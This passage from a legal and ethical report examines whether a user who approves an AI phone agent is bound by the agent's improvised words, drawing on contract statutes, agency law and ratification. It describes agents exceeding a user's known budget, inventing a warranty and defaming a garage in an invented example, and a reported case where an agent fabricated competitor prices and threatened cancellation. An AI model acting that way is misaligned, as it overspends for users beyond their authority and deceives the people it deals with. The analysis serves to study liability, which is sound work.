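# Is a user who says "yes" responsible for what their AI agent then says?

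## What happens between the approval and the agent's words

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as searching websites, filling in forms, sending messages and, increasingly, making telephone calls. Many agents show the user a short description of a proposed action and go ahead only if the user answers "yes". In a phone call or a negotiation, though, the agent composes its sentences after the user has approved the action, in reply to another person. Some of those sentences may commit the user to paying money, be false, or damage somebody's reputation. Contract law, the law on compensating harm, and ethics may give different answers about whether the user is responsible for them.

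In this report, the user is the person or business the agent acts for. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the agent and designs its approval prompts. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, such as a garage, a landlord or another company's AI agent. Approval is the user's short assent to a proposed action, given before the agent's exact words exist. Improvised words are anything the agent then says or writes that the user neither dictated nor saw.

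Technology companies have offered automated calls to businesses for several years, and several released or began testing new versions in the autumn of 2026. Google had announced a "Call for me" function the year before, and it now began testing calls by its Gemini assistant with Pixel 11 owners, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). In November, Bell reported in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) that the agent would book appointments and wait on hold for paying subscribers. Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX, also negotiates bills, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026).

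### From the request to the spoken sentence

An agent starts a call with a goal and some facts. A booking may need only a few facts. Google, for example, takes details such as the preferred time, type of service and party size, and confirms them before it calls the business. A negotiation needs more, such as the account number, the current price and some idea of what would count as a good result.

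The agent then proposes the call. Hai Call, a service still in testing, outlines a plan and doesn't dial until the user says "yes", according to Foroudian's *Hai AI phone call assistant* (2026). A rival service, CALL-E, also waits for the user to approve the exact plan of each call, according to a company press release on LiveNews.co.nz, *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026).

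In a typical design, software turns the counterparty's speech into text, the language model writes a reply based on that text, its instructions and the conversation so far, and a synthetic voice speaks the reply. This repeats each time the counterparty speaks. Because each reply depends on the one before, an unexpected question early in the call can take the rest of it in a direction the user never considered. If the counterparty asks for a fact the user did not supply, the model may say it does not know, stop and ask the user, or give an answer that merely sounds plausible, and the user's approval did not specify which.

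Some errors come more from timing than from the model's choice of terms. Teng Ren, chief executive of the company behind CALL-E, gives the hypothetical example of a restaurant host who says "Tuesday at…" and pauses to check the book. The agent cuts in and accepts a time the host never gave. Ren is selling a remedy for this problem, but the example still shows how an agent could announce an agreement that neither side had reached.

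The user may be able to follow the call as it happens. Grok and Gemini both provide a live transcript and let the user take over, and a Grok user can also hang up at any time, as EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* noted on 4 December 2026. A provider can also add a second approval near the end of the call. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes a call, posted in November by the technology creator Peter Yang, in which Grok Bot bargained with the cable company Comcast for about 25 minutes. Yang says the agent turned down three attempts to sell extra services, used a competitor's offer as leverage, and asked for approval before accepting the final terms. This let Yang see the price before agreeing to it, but Comcast's representative had already heard everything the agent said while bargaining.

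### What the approval prompt can disclose

The agent built by the French company Mistral AI stops for approval before it sends an email, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. The email can already be fully written at that point, so a user who approves it unread has passed up a chance to read it, while a user who approves a phone call has no such chance because there is no text.

A call prompt can name the business, the purpose of the call and the information the agent will share. It can also set limits, such as a maximum price, whether the agent may accept an offer or must bring it back to the user, and what the agent should do when it lacks a fact. It cannot show the agent's replies, because they depend on what the counterparty asks or offers. If a price limit is missing, the provider or the user could have added it, but nobody could have specified the agent's exact replies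 in advance.

In *Approvals, security, and privacy*, its general instructions to Grok Bot users, xAI comes close to recognising this. When an action needs approval, the conversation shows the proposed operation and its inputs, and the user can allow it once, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which can save a rule for matching actions. EconoTimes reported that each phone call needs its own approval. The guidance recommends explicit boundaries for purchases, outgoing messages and the acceptance of legal terms. It also tells users not to approve an action whose target or effect they cannot identify, and to ask for an explanation or a draft first. That is sound advice for an email or a file deletion, but taken literally it would rule out most telephone bargaining, where the user knows the target and can only guess at the effect. A draft would help only with the opening lines of the call.

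All this assumes that users read what the prompt does show. They may not, because people pay less attention when they have to answer many prompts, an effect called approval fatigue.

### An invented example: the garage

The following case is invented. A user's car needs new brakes, and earlier in the conversation the user mentioned to the agent a quote of $600. The agent asks: "Shall I call the garage and arrange the brake repair?" The user says "Yes". On the call, the agent does the following:

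- (a) it agrees to a $1,400 job, with a $200 deposit that the garage will not refund;
- (b) it says that the car is still under the maker's warranty, which is false;
- (c) it says that the previous garage faked its inspection reports.

The prompt named a garage and a repair, but it didn't mention a price, a deposit, a warranty or another garage. The $600 figure was in the conversation, so the agent had access to it, but the user never called it a limit. A person running the same errand for a friend would probably have treated it as one, or at least rung the friend before agreeing to more than double. The garage doesn't know about the $600 or the wording of the prompt. It has only heard a caller accept a price on a customer's behalf.

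The agent also made different kinds of statements. The $1,400 agreement is a promise, which the garage may want to enforce. The warranty statement is a false claim of fact that could mislead the garage about who will pay for the work. The remark about the inspection reports harms a business that is not on the call and may only hear of it weeks later. The user's responsibility might reasonably differ for each statement, even though the user said "yes" only once.

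### A documented call

A real case closely resembles (b), where the agent invents facts. In Business Insider's *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (2025), a journalist whose bill had risen by about $15 a month built a voice agent to get it lowered. The journalist spent about an hour cloning their own voice from a radio interview, entering the account information, giving the agent the goal of a lower price and programming it to be impatient.

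The agent made up lower rates at competing companies and cited them to the customer service representative. Over five minutes it repeatedly threatened to cancel the service. The representative replied that the company did not match competitors' prices and had no better offer, and showed no sign of suspecting that the caller was a machine. When the agent asked for a transfer to someone with more power to help, the journalist cut it off, fearing that it might actually get the service cancelled. The call did not produce a deal.

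The journalist specified the goal, the tone and the personal details, and the agent invented the evidence. The threats to cancel are harder to attribute to either one. They served the goal, and the journalist had asked for impatience but did not want to lose the service. The agent had turned an instruction about tone into something close to a decision about substance.

Only six months earlier, for a similar experiment with a bank, the journalist had generated every sentence beforehand, saved each as an audio file and played them on cue, so the caller knew every word in advance. Using the newer tool was more like writing a character and letting it talk, which creates the problem of improvised words.

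A slightly older case shows how much the instruction matters. On Radiolab (2024), the journalist Evan Ratliff described how a clone of his voice complained to a company about slow internet at home. "I didn't tell it to say that," Ratliff said. But he had told it to have a customer service problem suited to whichever company it was calling, which invited it to invent one. The Business Insider journalist's agent invented facts without any such instruction.

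Neither story shows how often agents do this, and both involve tools older than the products of late 2026. The journalist in the Business Insider story personally configured the agent and listened to the call, which is more control than the user in the garage example had, but the call didn't involve a "yes". It is good evidence that an agent can fill gaps with falsehoods while pursuing a legitimate goal, but it isn't evidence of what an approval covers.

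### Four questions inside "responsible"

Grok Bot runs on accounts with the software company Cursor. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make the customer the "caller of record", solely responsible for the agent's actions "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized by customer". The terms describe approval controls as "aids only". The provider accepts liability only to the extent that its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused the loss.

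One clause makes the customer responsible for "charges, commitments, communications, and other consequences". These are different things, and whether the customer is "responsible" for them is at least four separate questions.

Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating an agent's act as the act of a particular person. If the law attributes the agent's call to the user, it treats the user as having spoken to the garage. Attribution alone does not settle who must pay for anything.

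The $1,400 job and the deposit raise the question of whether the contract binds the user. In the United States, much of the discussion starts from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted. It covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can "probably" enter into binding transactions for their users, and treats who bears the cost of a mistake as a separate question. A user may still be able to cancel a valid contract because of an error.

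The garage may lose a day's work, the previous garage may lose customers, and the user may lose $200. The Grok Bot Terms affect who pays for such harm, since they also require the customer to indemnify the provider, that is, to cover claims against it that arise from the customer's calls. But the Terms are an agreement between user and provider, so they cannot by themselves take away a claim that either garage has. Hembree, who read the Terms for a local news site in Kentucky, likewise cautioned that they do not settle every question of liability.

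Whether someone deserves blame is a moral question that depends on what they knew, could have foreseen or could have prevented. The answer can differ from whether they have to pay. The user might owe the $200 deposit without having done anything wrong. But if the user saw the remark about faked reports appear in the live transcript, found it funny and let the call continue, they would deserve blame even if the previous garage never learned of it.

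### An AI agent is not a legal agent

The word "agent" can also cause confusion. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and can bind that person to contracts. Examples are an estate agent and a bar manager who orders stock for the bar. A legal agent owes duties to the principal and can be sued, neither of which is true of software. Stern and Greenwood write in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that an AI agent is not a legal entity, so it can neither hold liability nor make an agreement in its own name. They still consider it well settled that such software can form contracts for its users, which is a more confident reading of the same model law than the Future of Privacy Forum's "probably".

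Stern and Greenwood add that although the software is not the user's legal agent, the company operating it might be. A user could argue in court that the company was their legal agent and therefore owed them the strict duty of loyalty that agents owe their principals. Stern and Greenwood say only that this relationship "may" exist, and a court would consider, among other things, the terms the user had accepted and how the user had set up the software.

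Even where agency law does not apply, it offers concepts for the garage's situation. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted, apparent authority on what the principal led the other side reasonably to believe, and ratification on whether the principal accepted the deal afterwards. How well these concepts fit a program, which may have no beliefs in the relevant sense, is part of the dispute.

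There are three views on who should be responsible for what the agent says. On the first, the user is responsible for everything it says, because they chose to have it speak for them. On the second, the user is responsible only for what they approved, which in the garage example is a brake repair at about $600. On the third, the provider is responsible, because it built the agent, wrote the prompt and was best placed to stop the agent from making things up.

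## The view that the user answers for everything the agent says

Suppose the garage has set aside a day for the brakes when the user learns about the $1,400 and refuses to pay. On the first of the three views, the user has no excuse. The agent accepted the price while speaking for the user, so the user accepted it. The approval prompt didn't include a price, but that makes no difference, because the user became responsible by putting the agent on the phone.

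Lawmakers were drawn to something like this view long before language models existed, when a typical automated contract was an order for parts sent from one company's computer to another's. Some of the rules they wrote support it much more strongly than others.

### Why the user rather than the garage

The simplest argument is that an AI agent is a tool, and people have to accept the results of the tools they use. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) makes this argument in its official comments, which state that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no volition of its own.

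The user also chose the tool and stands to gain from it. If the agent had talked the garage down to $450, the user would expect the garage to honour that price, even if nobody on the user's side had reviewed the deal. If the user could enforce good bargains and disown bad ones, the garage would bear the risk of the negotiation.

The garage can rely only on what the agent says. In *Agent*, Reagle (1999) described the same problem in an early system called the Platform for Privacy Preferences. A program compared the user's privacy settings with a website's stated practices and, if they matched, agreed on the user's behalf. The website could not tell whether the user had thought about the agreement or the program had acted alone. The garage is worse off because it could also mistake a synthetic voice for the customer's own.

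Reagle also listed the ways such a program was likely to disappoint its user. The user might not know what they wanted or might express it ambiguously. The program might record clear wishes badly, or record them well and still act on them with poor results. The garage can't prevent any of this. The user could at least have said "no more than $600". The program's failings depend mostly on the provider, but it was the user, not the garage, who picked the provider.

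These arguments strongly support making the user, rather than the garage, bear the loss, but they give much weaker support for making the user, rather than the provider, bear it in the end.

### Software without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. The user never intended to pay $1,400, and if the agent cannot intend anything, it might seem that nobody agreed to the price. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using a program. They propose applying objective standards, which courts already use for people. A court can presume that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences of an act, or it can set intentions aside and ask whether the conduct was reasonable.

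Contract law already takes a party's intention to be whatever a reasonable person would infer from their words and conduct. If the user had phoned the garage personally and said "fine, $1,400" while privately hoping to pay $600, that hope would not have counted. Ayres and Balkin conclude that a person whose AI agent makes a contract cannot object that they didn't know what the agent was doing. They base this on the more general principle that people should not owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one.

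Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker understood the fear the words would cause. Otherwise, people might keep quiet to avoid being punished for an innocent mistake. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. One could reply that the user does have liberty and is the one held liable. Ayres and Balkin would probably accept that liability will discourage some users, because they want people to bear the risks of deciding to use AI in the first place.

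The essay supports the first view less than it seems to, though. Outside contract law, Ayres and Balkin's objective standard may be strict liability or negligence, and under negligence a careful user is not liable. They also assign duties to people other than the user. Designers can be liable for a defective design, and a company that hosts a program for others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. A warning to users does not excuse a careless design. A court that followed the essay could hold the user to the $1,400 and still find the provider at fault for building an agent that more than doubles a known quote without asking.

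If the user had sent a friend to the garage with instructions to spend about $600, and the friend had agreed to $1,400, the deal would not automatically have bound the user. A court would have asked what authority the friend had, or appeared to have. If replacing the friend with software should not reduce the user's responsibility, it is hard to see why doing so should increase it.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to speak of machine intentions. They propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, but they still prefer attributing the conduct to people over giving AI systems legal personhood. The user's responsibility therefore doesn't depend on settling whether software can intend anything. It may depend more on how independent the software becomes. *Machines Without Principals*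 treats today's machines as instruments of the people and companies behind them, including anyone who helped shape how the machine makes decisions, but allows that fully autonomous machines may be quite different.

### What the American statutes settle

A calling agent seems to fit the definition of an electronic agent in section 2 of UETA, because nobody reviews its replies, even though the user reviewed the proposal to call. The drafters' examples were much simpler, such as an online bookshop that confirms orders by machine and a carmaker whose computer reorders parts. But they foresaw programs that might learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves, and they left the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

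Section 14 concerns whether there can be a contract at all. Two electronic agents can form one even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms, and so can an electronic agent and a person. The drafters' comment rejects the argument that no contract exists because no human intended it at that moment. States have mostly enacted this wording unchanged, and the Massachusetts legislature's *Section 14* matches the model law.

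The garage's call falls under the rule for an agent dealing with a person, but the section's example fits it awkwardly. In the example, the person knows, or has reason to know, that their own action will lead the electronic agent to complete the deal. A receptionist who thinks the caller is human does not know this. The drafters introduced the example with "including", so it probably isn't a requirement, but they were plainly thinking of people who click a button on a website.

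Section 14 does not identify whom the contract binds, and it leaves the contract's terms to other law. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which is close to circular taken alone. The comment adds that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, so nobody can attribute the record to the machine instead of the person "operating or programing" it. In the carmaker's case, one company both operates and programs the agent. In the garage case, the provider did nearly all the programming, and the user's only part in operating the agent was to mention a quote and say "yes".

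The comment gives three examples of attribution: a person types their own name on an order, an authorized employee types that person's name, and a computer places an order when stock levels fall within set parameters. The employee acts within their authority and the computer within its parameters, but the user will say that their agent exceeded such limits on the phone.

In their introductory note to UETA, the drafters wrote that the actions of machines that people program and use "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. This is the clearest support for the first view and states nearly all of it. But the note is not part of the operative sections, and in it the drafters also insisted that UETA is not a general contracting statute and leaves the rules of attribution to existing law.

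A phone call raises a further difficulty because UETA applies to electronic records and signatures, and its comments exclude speech that nobody stores. A recording of the call could count as a record, as could a saved transcript. Without either, a court would have to rely on ordinary contract law alone. UETA also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, but this is harder when one side doesn't know it is dealing with a machine.

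Congress passed a similar national rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under 15 USC 7001(h), nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Proskauer suggests that courts in New York, the one state without UETA, might rely on this provision because the state's own electronic signature statute does not mention electronic agents.

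Congress did not define "legally attributable". An article on the clause by the AI company TinyFish traces the omission to a Senate report on an earlier version of the bill, which left attribution to existing common law. The garage therefore can't use E-SIGN to prove that the call counts as the user's act. It has to prove that by other means before E-SIGN protects the contract from an objection to the use of software.

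### Where the intention comes from

The comment to section 14 of UETA explains that a contract can exist without a human decision about its terms because "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". This makes sense for a stock-ordering system. The company decided in advance to buy more brake pads when it had fewer than fifty, and the computer carried out that decision.

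Proskauer objects that the explanation assumes the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing. A developer might build a shopping agent that favours a preferred retailer even when the user could get a better deal elsewhere. Proskauer doubts that a small mismatch would shift liability away from the user, but expects harder questions if the mismatch is large. In the garage example, the problem arises even without a conflict of interest. The provider intended the agent to complete tasks and the user intended to get the brakes fixed for about $600, but neither decided on $1,400.

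Singapore's Court of Appeal used the older reasoning in 2020, when it refused to let a mistake excuse cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at roughly 250 times the market rate. To decide what the parties knew, the court asked what the programmer knew, reasoning that a deterministic program can do only what its programmer put into it. TinyFish notes that the court limited this reasoning to deterministic programs. It poorly fits a language model that composes its replies during a call, because nobody who worked on the model could have known about this garage or its price.

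### Rules that point to the user

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries that December, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it was written with AI systems in mind, including systems that third parties operate and users can barely control.

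Under Article 5, which resembles section 14 of UETA, a contract isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 goes further and sets rules for attributing the system's actions. If the parties agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

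The guide identifies that person as whoever has the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in light of all the circumstances. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. The person need not have known about the individual operations that followed from their use of the system.

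In the garage example, most of the factors support holding the user responsible. The user started the agent, the contract concerned the user's car, and the user would have benefited from working brakes. It is less clear who had control, because the provider controlled the model's behavior and the content of the approval prompt, while the user could have set a price limit and did not. The user could also argue that their purpose in using the agent was to arrange a repair at about $600, not to agree to $1,400. That reading would be hard to reconcile with the rule on unexpected outcomes, because almost any unwelcome result would then fall outside the user's purpose.

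Attributing the call to the user would not settle who must pay, which Article 7 expressly leaves to other law. UNCITRAL does, however, describe attribution as ordinarily a first step towards deciding liability. The guide also leaves unaffected any claim the user may have against a provider over the system's design or operation.

UNCITRAL leans towards the user's responsibility elsewhere. Under article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, and the guide extends this to breaking a contract. The guide starts from the principle that a party using such a system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces, although an optional article 8 relaxes this for some unexpected actions. A car owner arranging a repair is unlikely to be using the system in trade. The Model Law can apply to consumer contracts, but any consumer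 protection law takes priority.

Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) comes closest to enacting this view. A party that uses an electronic agent to enter into a contract is bound by the terms, whether or not it reviewed them or the agent's actions. A court does not have to decide separately whose act it was.

The rule has limits. A party dealing with an electronic agent is bound only if someone representing that party could have reviewed the terms before the contract was formed. This mainly protects the garage, but its receptionist heard the price before accepting the booking. If the garage had also used an AI agent, each side would have been dealing with the other's software, and on one reading both could invoke the protection. Another subsection can, under complicated conditions, prevent a contract from forming when an electronic agent makes a material error while dealing directly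 with a person. The user would have to show that accepting $1,400 was such an error and not just a bad bargain.

### California removes one excuse

The electronic-commerce rules concern contracts, so they offer little help to someone who made no deal but lost money because of an agent's words. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with harm more generally. When a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

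AB 316 therefore applies to the provider as well as the user. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it leaves other defences in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (each party's share of the blame). A user could try to show that the agent's words did not cause the loss, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen them, or that the provider's design was mostly to blame.

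Some of these arguments will sound much like the forbidden one. "The agent did it by itself" is no longer a defence, but "no reasonable person would have expected the agent to do this" may be, and the same evidence could support both. Unlike the first, the second argument concerns what a person could have known, which can vary with the task and the warnings the user received.

AB 316 also removes a defence without creating a new claim, so a plaintiff still has to show that the user broke some legal duty. It therefore probably matters more to the previous garage, which may have lost customers, than to the new garage, which complains that the user won't keep to a deal. Courts may not need a statute to reach a similar result. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's bad advice, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

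In mid-2026, Baker McKenzie found few American statutes or court decisions that explicitly mention AI agents, and based its advice mostly on older principles of contract, agency and harm. It still expected courts and regulators generally to look to the people and companies behind an agent. That expectation is well founded, but it covers both providers and users, so either could quote it against the other.

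### A warning from 1999

Even the stricter rule that UETA's drafters had the chance to adopt included explicit exceptions. According to TinyFish, a preliminary working-group memorandum submitted to them in 1999 proposed to treat an electronic agent's operations as the user's own acts, but would have kept defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation".

The final text contains neither the general rule nor the list of defences, but traces of most of them remain:

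- **Lack of authority.** The employee in the drafters' example acts with authority, and section 9 leaves existing law on attribution unchanged.
- **Hijacking.** The comments mention the possibility that a hacker intervened, and treat security procedures as evidence of who really sent a record.
- **Malfunction.** The comments to section 10 send errors by the electronic agent mainly to the general law of mistake.
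- **Unpredictable operation.** Nothing corresponds to this defence, apart from the suggestion that courts might one day have to read the definition of an electronic agent differently.

The missing defence is the most important one for improvised words, and it would be difficult to apply. A stock-ordering computer behaves unpredictably when something has gone wrong, but a language model's exact replies are unpredictable even when it is working properly. UNCITRAL's guide treats unpredictability as a distinguishing feature of AI systems. A defence based on unpredictable wording alone would let users disown almost any sentence their agents spoke, but with no defence for unpredictability, a user who asked for a brake repair would be responsible if the agent bought a car.

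A workable defence would have to rest on whether the user could predict the kind of result, rather than the exact wording. The user could not have predicted the sentence in which the agent accepted the price, but someone who asks an agent to "arrange" a repair can predict that it may agree to some price. The dispute is then about how far from $600 that price could reasonably be.

### The $1,400 job

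The user's weakest argument is that nobody on their side reviewed the price. Section 14 of UETA, E-SIGN, article 5 of the Model Law and Uganda's statute would each defeat it where they apply. If the call left no record and UETA does not apply, the user is hardly better off, because under ordinary contract law, agreement depends on what the other side could reasonably understand.

Whether the acceptance was the user's act is harder to decide in the United States than under the Model Law or in Uganda, because neither UETA nor E-SIGN settles it directly. If a court does attribute the acceptance to the user, it must determine the effect from the context and surrounding circumstances under section 9 of UETA. The context favours the garage, which heard an unqualified acceptance and had no way of learning about the $600. The result could change under doctrines such as apparent authority if the garage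 had reason to doubt the caller.

If the contract binds the user and the user cancels, the garage can keep the $200 deposit and may have a claim for further losses. The user could then try to recover the money from the provider. Proskauer expects disputes to proceed this way. In its example, an agent told to buy running shoes for under $100 pays £250. The shop and the user argue first, and the user may then turn to the developer. But the terms of early agent products generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to cover claims arising from its use, and the Grok Bot Terms are similar. If courts enforce such terms, a user who loses to the garage is likely to bear the whole cost.

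The user's best argument is that the agent stopped acting for them when it went past $600. An employee who ignored a known budget could not easily claim to have had authority, and none of the drafters' three examples would cover a stock-ordering computer that exceeded its parameters. The garage would answer that $600 was only a quote, not a limit.

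## The view that the user answers only for what was approved

A friend would have needed the user's authority to agree to $1,400 for them, and the second view applies the same requirement to software. The user answers for what they allowed the agent to do by saying "yes", but not for anything the agent said beyond that permission, however convincing it sounded on the phone.

The best support for this view comes from the law of agency, which has long dealt with people who receive short instructions and have to work out the details themselves. American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that is not itself binding.

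### What a "yes" authorises

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has actual authority only if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants it to act that way. On a phone call, the agent learns the price after the user has said "yes". Even if the agent reasonably believed that the user wanted a booking, it may be unreasonable, once it hears the price, to believe that they want one at $1,400.

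Section 2.02 adds acts that are "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a free course text, distinguishes express authority to do what the principal directed from implied authority to do what the task requires. Someone who has to drive a package across the country can buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. In the casebook's brake repair example, a mechanic doesn't need express permission to use a half-inch socket, but an instruction to fix the brakes doesn't allow the mechanic to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

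Implied authority makes the second view less strict than its name suggests. If the "yes" covered only the words in the prompt, the agent could not have chosen between Tuesday and Thursday or given the garage the user's phone number. To be of any use, an approval must cover some of the words the agent improvises.

Under section 2.02, which ones depends first on any meaning that the agent knows the principal intended. If there is none, it depends on how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the instruction in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of. The $600 quote is such a circumstance, since the user mentioned it in the same conversation. The user may even find this easier to prove than with a friend, because the provider's software usually keeps a record of what the user typed.

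### The price, the extra work and the deposit

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The manager then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to do this, given the urgency and the lack of other directions.

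In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai consider a similar errand with a $100 spending limit. If the agent spends $150 and this exceeds its authority, the agent must pay the extra $50.

The garage case falls between these examples, because the user mentioned a figure but didn't call it a limit. A quote still tells the agent roughly what the user expects to pay. A reasonable person might accept $650 without checking, but would hesitate at more than double the quote. The agent could also have checked easily. The assistant couldn't interrupt the manager, but an AI agent can send a message in seconds, and in Peter Yang's call to Comcast the agent did ask before it accepted the final terms. On these facts, the agent probably had no actual authority to agree to $1,400.

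The answer could be different if the user had said "get it fixed today, whatever it costs". Desai and Riedl note that principals who give an agent wide discretion are bound by the agent's reasonable choices.

The example leaves open what the $1,400 would buy. If the garage explains that it can't safely fit new brake pads without replacing the worn discs, the discs are part of the repair, although the agent should still ask about the price. If the extra $800 includes a new exhaust, the agent has no authority to order it, because the user can have working brakes without one. The garage hasn't seen the car yet, so a sensible caller would put off any work until someone has checked that it's needed.

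Whether the user answers for the deposit depends on whether the garage requires it. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a Nebraska case that Open Casebook reprints, a man signed his elderly mother's admission papers at a nursing home. He had signed medical documents for her for years, and she had agreed that he would do whatever the office needed. One of the papers, which he said he had not read, sent all future disputes to arbitration instead of court. The court held that the son had authority to sign the papers the home required, but not the arbitration agreement, which was optional and gave up his mother's right to a jury trial.

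By the same reasoning, if the garage takes no bookings without a deposit, paying a modest one is incidental to arranging the repair. If the receptionist only offered a small discount for paying in advance, the deposit looks more like the arbitration agreement. But even a compulsory deposit won't help the garage much here, because this one secured a booking at $1,400, and if the agent had no authority to make that booking, it also had no authority to pay a deposit on it.

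The user doesn't get a $600 repair, though, because the garage never offered one and a court wouldn't normally invent a cheaper contract. Based on actual authority alone, there is probably no contract with the user. In *Koricic* the nursing home had to prove the son's authority, so the garage would probably have to prove the agent's. The garage would then turn to apparent authority, which concerns what it could reasonably believe.

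### When the user says "great, thanks"

Suppose the agent then reports that the garage will repair the brakes on Thursday for $1,400, and the user replies "Great, thanks". Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act, which gives it the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority all along. A user who had a good defence before the report arrived can therefore lose it by replying this way.

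A principal who ratifies an agent's act after the fact is not bound if they did not know the material facts, unless they knew that some were missing and went ahead anyway. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, stated this rule in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018). Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, which reproduces a California jury instruction, includes a court ruling that the rule applies whether the principal ratifies in words or by conduct.

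The summary included the price but not the $200 deposit. Most people would want to know that they'd lose $200 by cancelling, so the deposit is probably material, and a user who thanked the agent without knowing about it has not ratified the deal. Once the user finds out about the deposit, they have to accept or refuse the whole deal; they can't accept the repair and reject the deposit. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that most legal systems don't allow this against the other party, because it would hold that party to terms they never agreed to.

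It is also unclear what "great, thanks" means. DeMott, the Restatement's principal drafter, writes that a principal has to make clear which conduct they are accepting, and that ambiguity counts against ratification. A user who thanks an agent may only mean that they have read the message. In a Colorado case DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's claim without permission and stole the $25,000. The client recovered the same amount from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the other driver's insurer argued that taking this money ratified the settlement. The court did not think it clearly did. A user who accepted a $200 credit from the provider as an apology could similarly argue that this did not clearly ratify what the agent said.

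The user is in a weaker position if they ignored a warning sign. Under section 4.06, a principal takes the risk of not knowing something if the facts they did know would have led a reasonable person to investigate. The Ninth Circuit repeats the Restatement's example of a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves its purchase without inspecting it. The principal is still bound by the purchase if the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring.

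A bank alert showing a $200 payment to the garage would probably be a warning sign of this kind, but general knowledge that AI agents make mistakes probably wouldn't be. In *Kristensen*, a company knew that a marketer it had hired might send advertisements by text message, and the marketer sent them unlawfully. The court did not expect the company to investigate merely because it knew about an ordinary form of marketing. An unopened transcript is harder to judge, because the user could easily find out about the deposit by reading it but has no particular reason to look.

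The same court took a broader approach the following year. According to Proskauer's *A Radical Change to Ratification* (2019), a divided panel held that a jury could find the owner of billions of dollars in student loans liable for the acts of debt collectors it had no direct contract with. The panel also held that ratification can create an agency relationship where none existed.

People can also ratify a deal by keeping what they got from it. In *Provident Bay Rd., LLC v NYSARC, Inc*, a New York court held a company to an agreement that another firm had signed on its behalf, because the company had sent invoices under the agreement and accepted the payments. A user who knows all the terms on Wednesday and drops the car off on Thursday is in much the same position.

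It is different if the user first hears about the $1,400 when they collect the car, since nobody can sensibly return fitted brake pads. In *Martin v. Hickman*, an 1897 Arkansas case, a principal sold some property before learning that his agent had exceeded his authority in buying it. The court held that he had not ratified the purchase merely by receiving the property and profiting from it. The law on unjust enrichment doesn't generally let people keep valuable services for nothing, so the user might still owe the garage a reasonable sum for the work, but that sum could be well below $1,400.

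Ratification also brings back an objection from the first view, because the user could ratify unauthorised deals only when the price is good. DeMott compares this to an option that only the principal holds. The Restatement reduces the unfairness by letting the other party withdraw before the principal ratifies, which English law does not allow. In Germany the other party can demand a decision, and two weeks' silence counts as a refusal. These rules don't help a garage that doesn't know the caller's authority is in doubt.

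### Documents signed in blank

Long before AI agents existed, people were agreeing to words they hadn't seen. A car buyer might sign a blank loan form and trust the dealer to fill in the figures later. If the dealer writes in the wrong amount, the buyer can say they never agreed to it, just as a user can say they never agreed to what their agent said.

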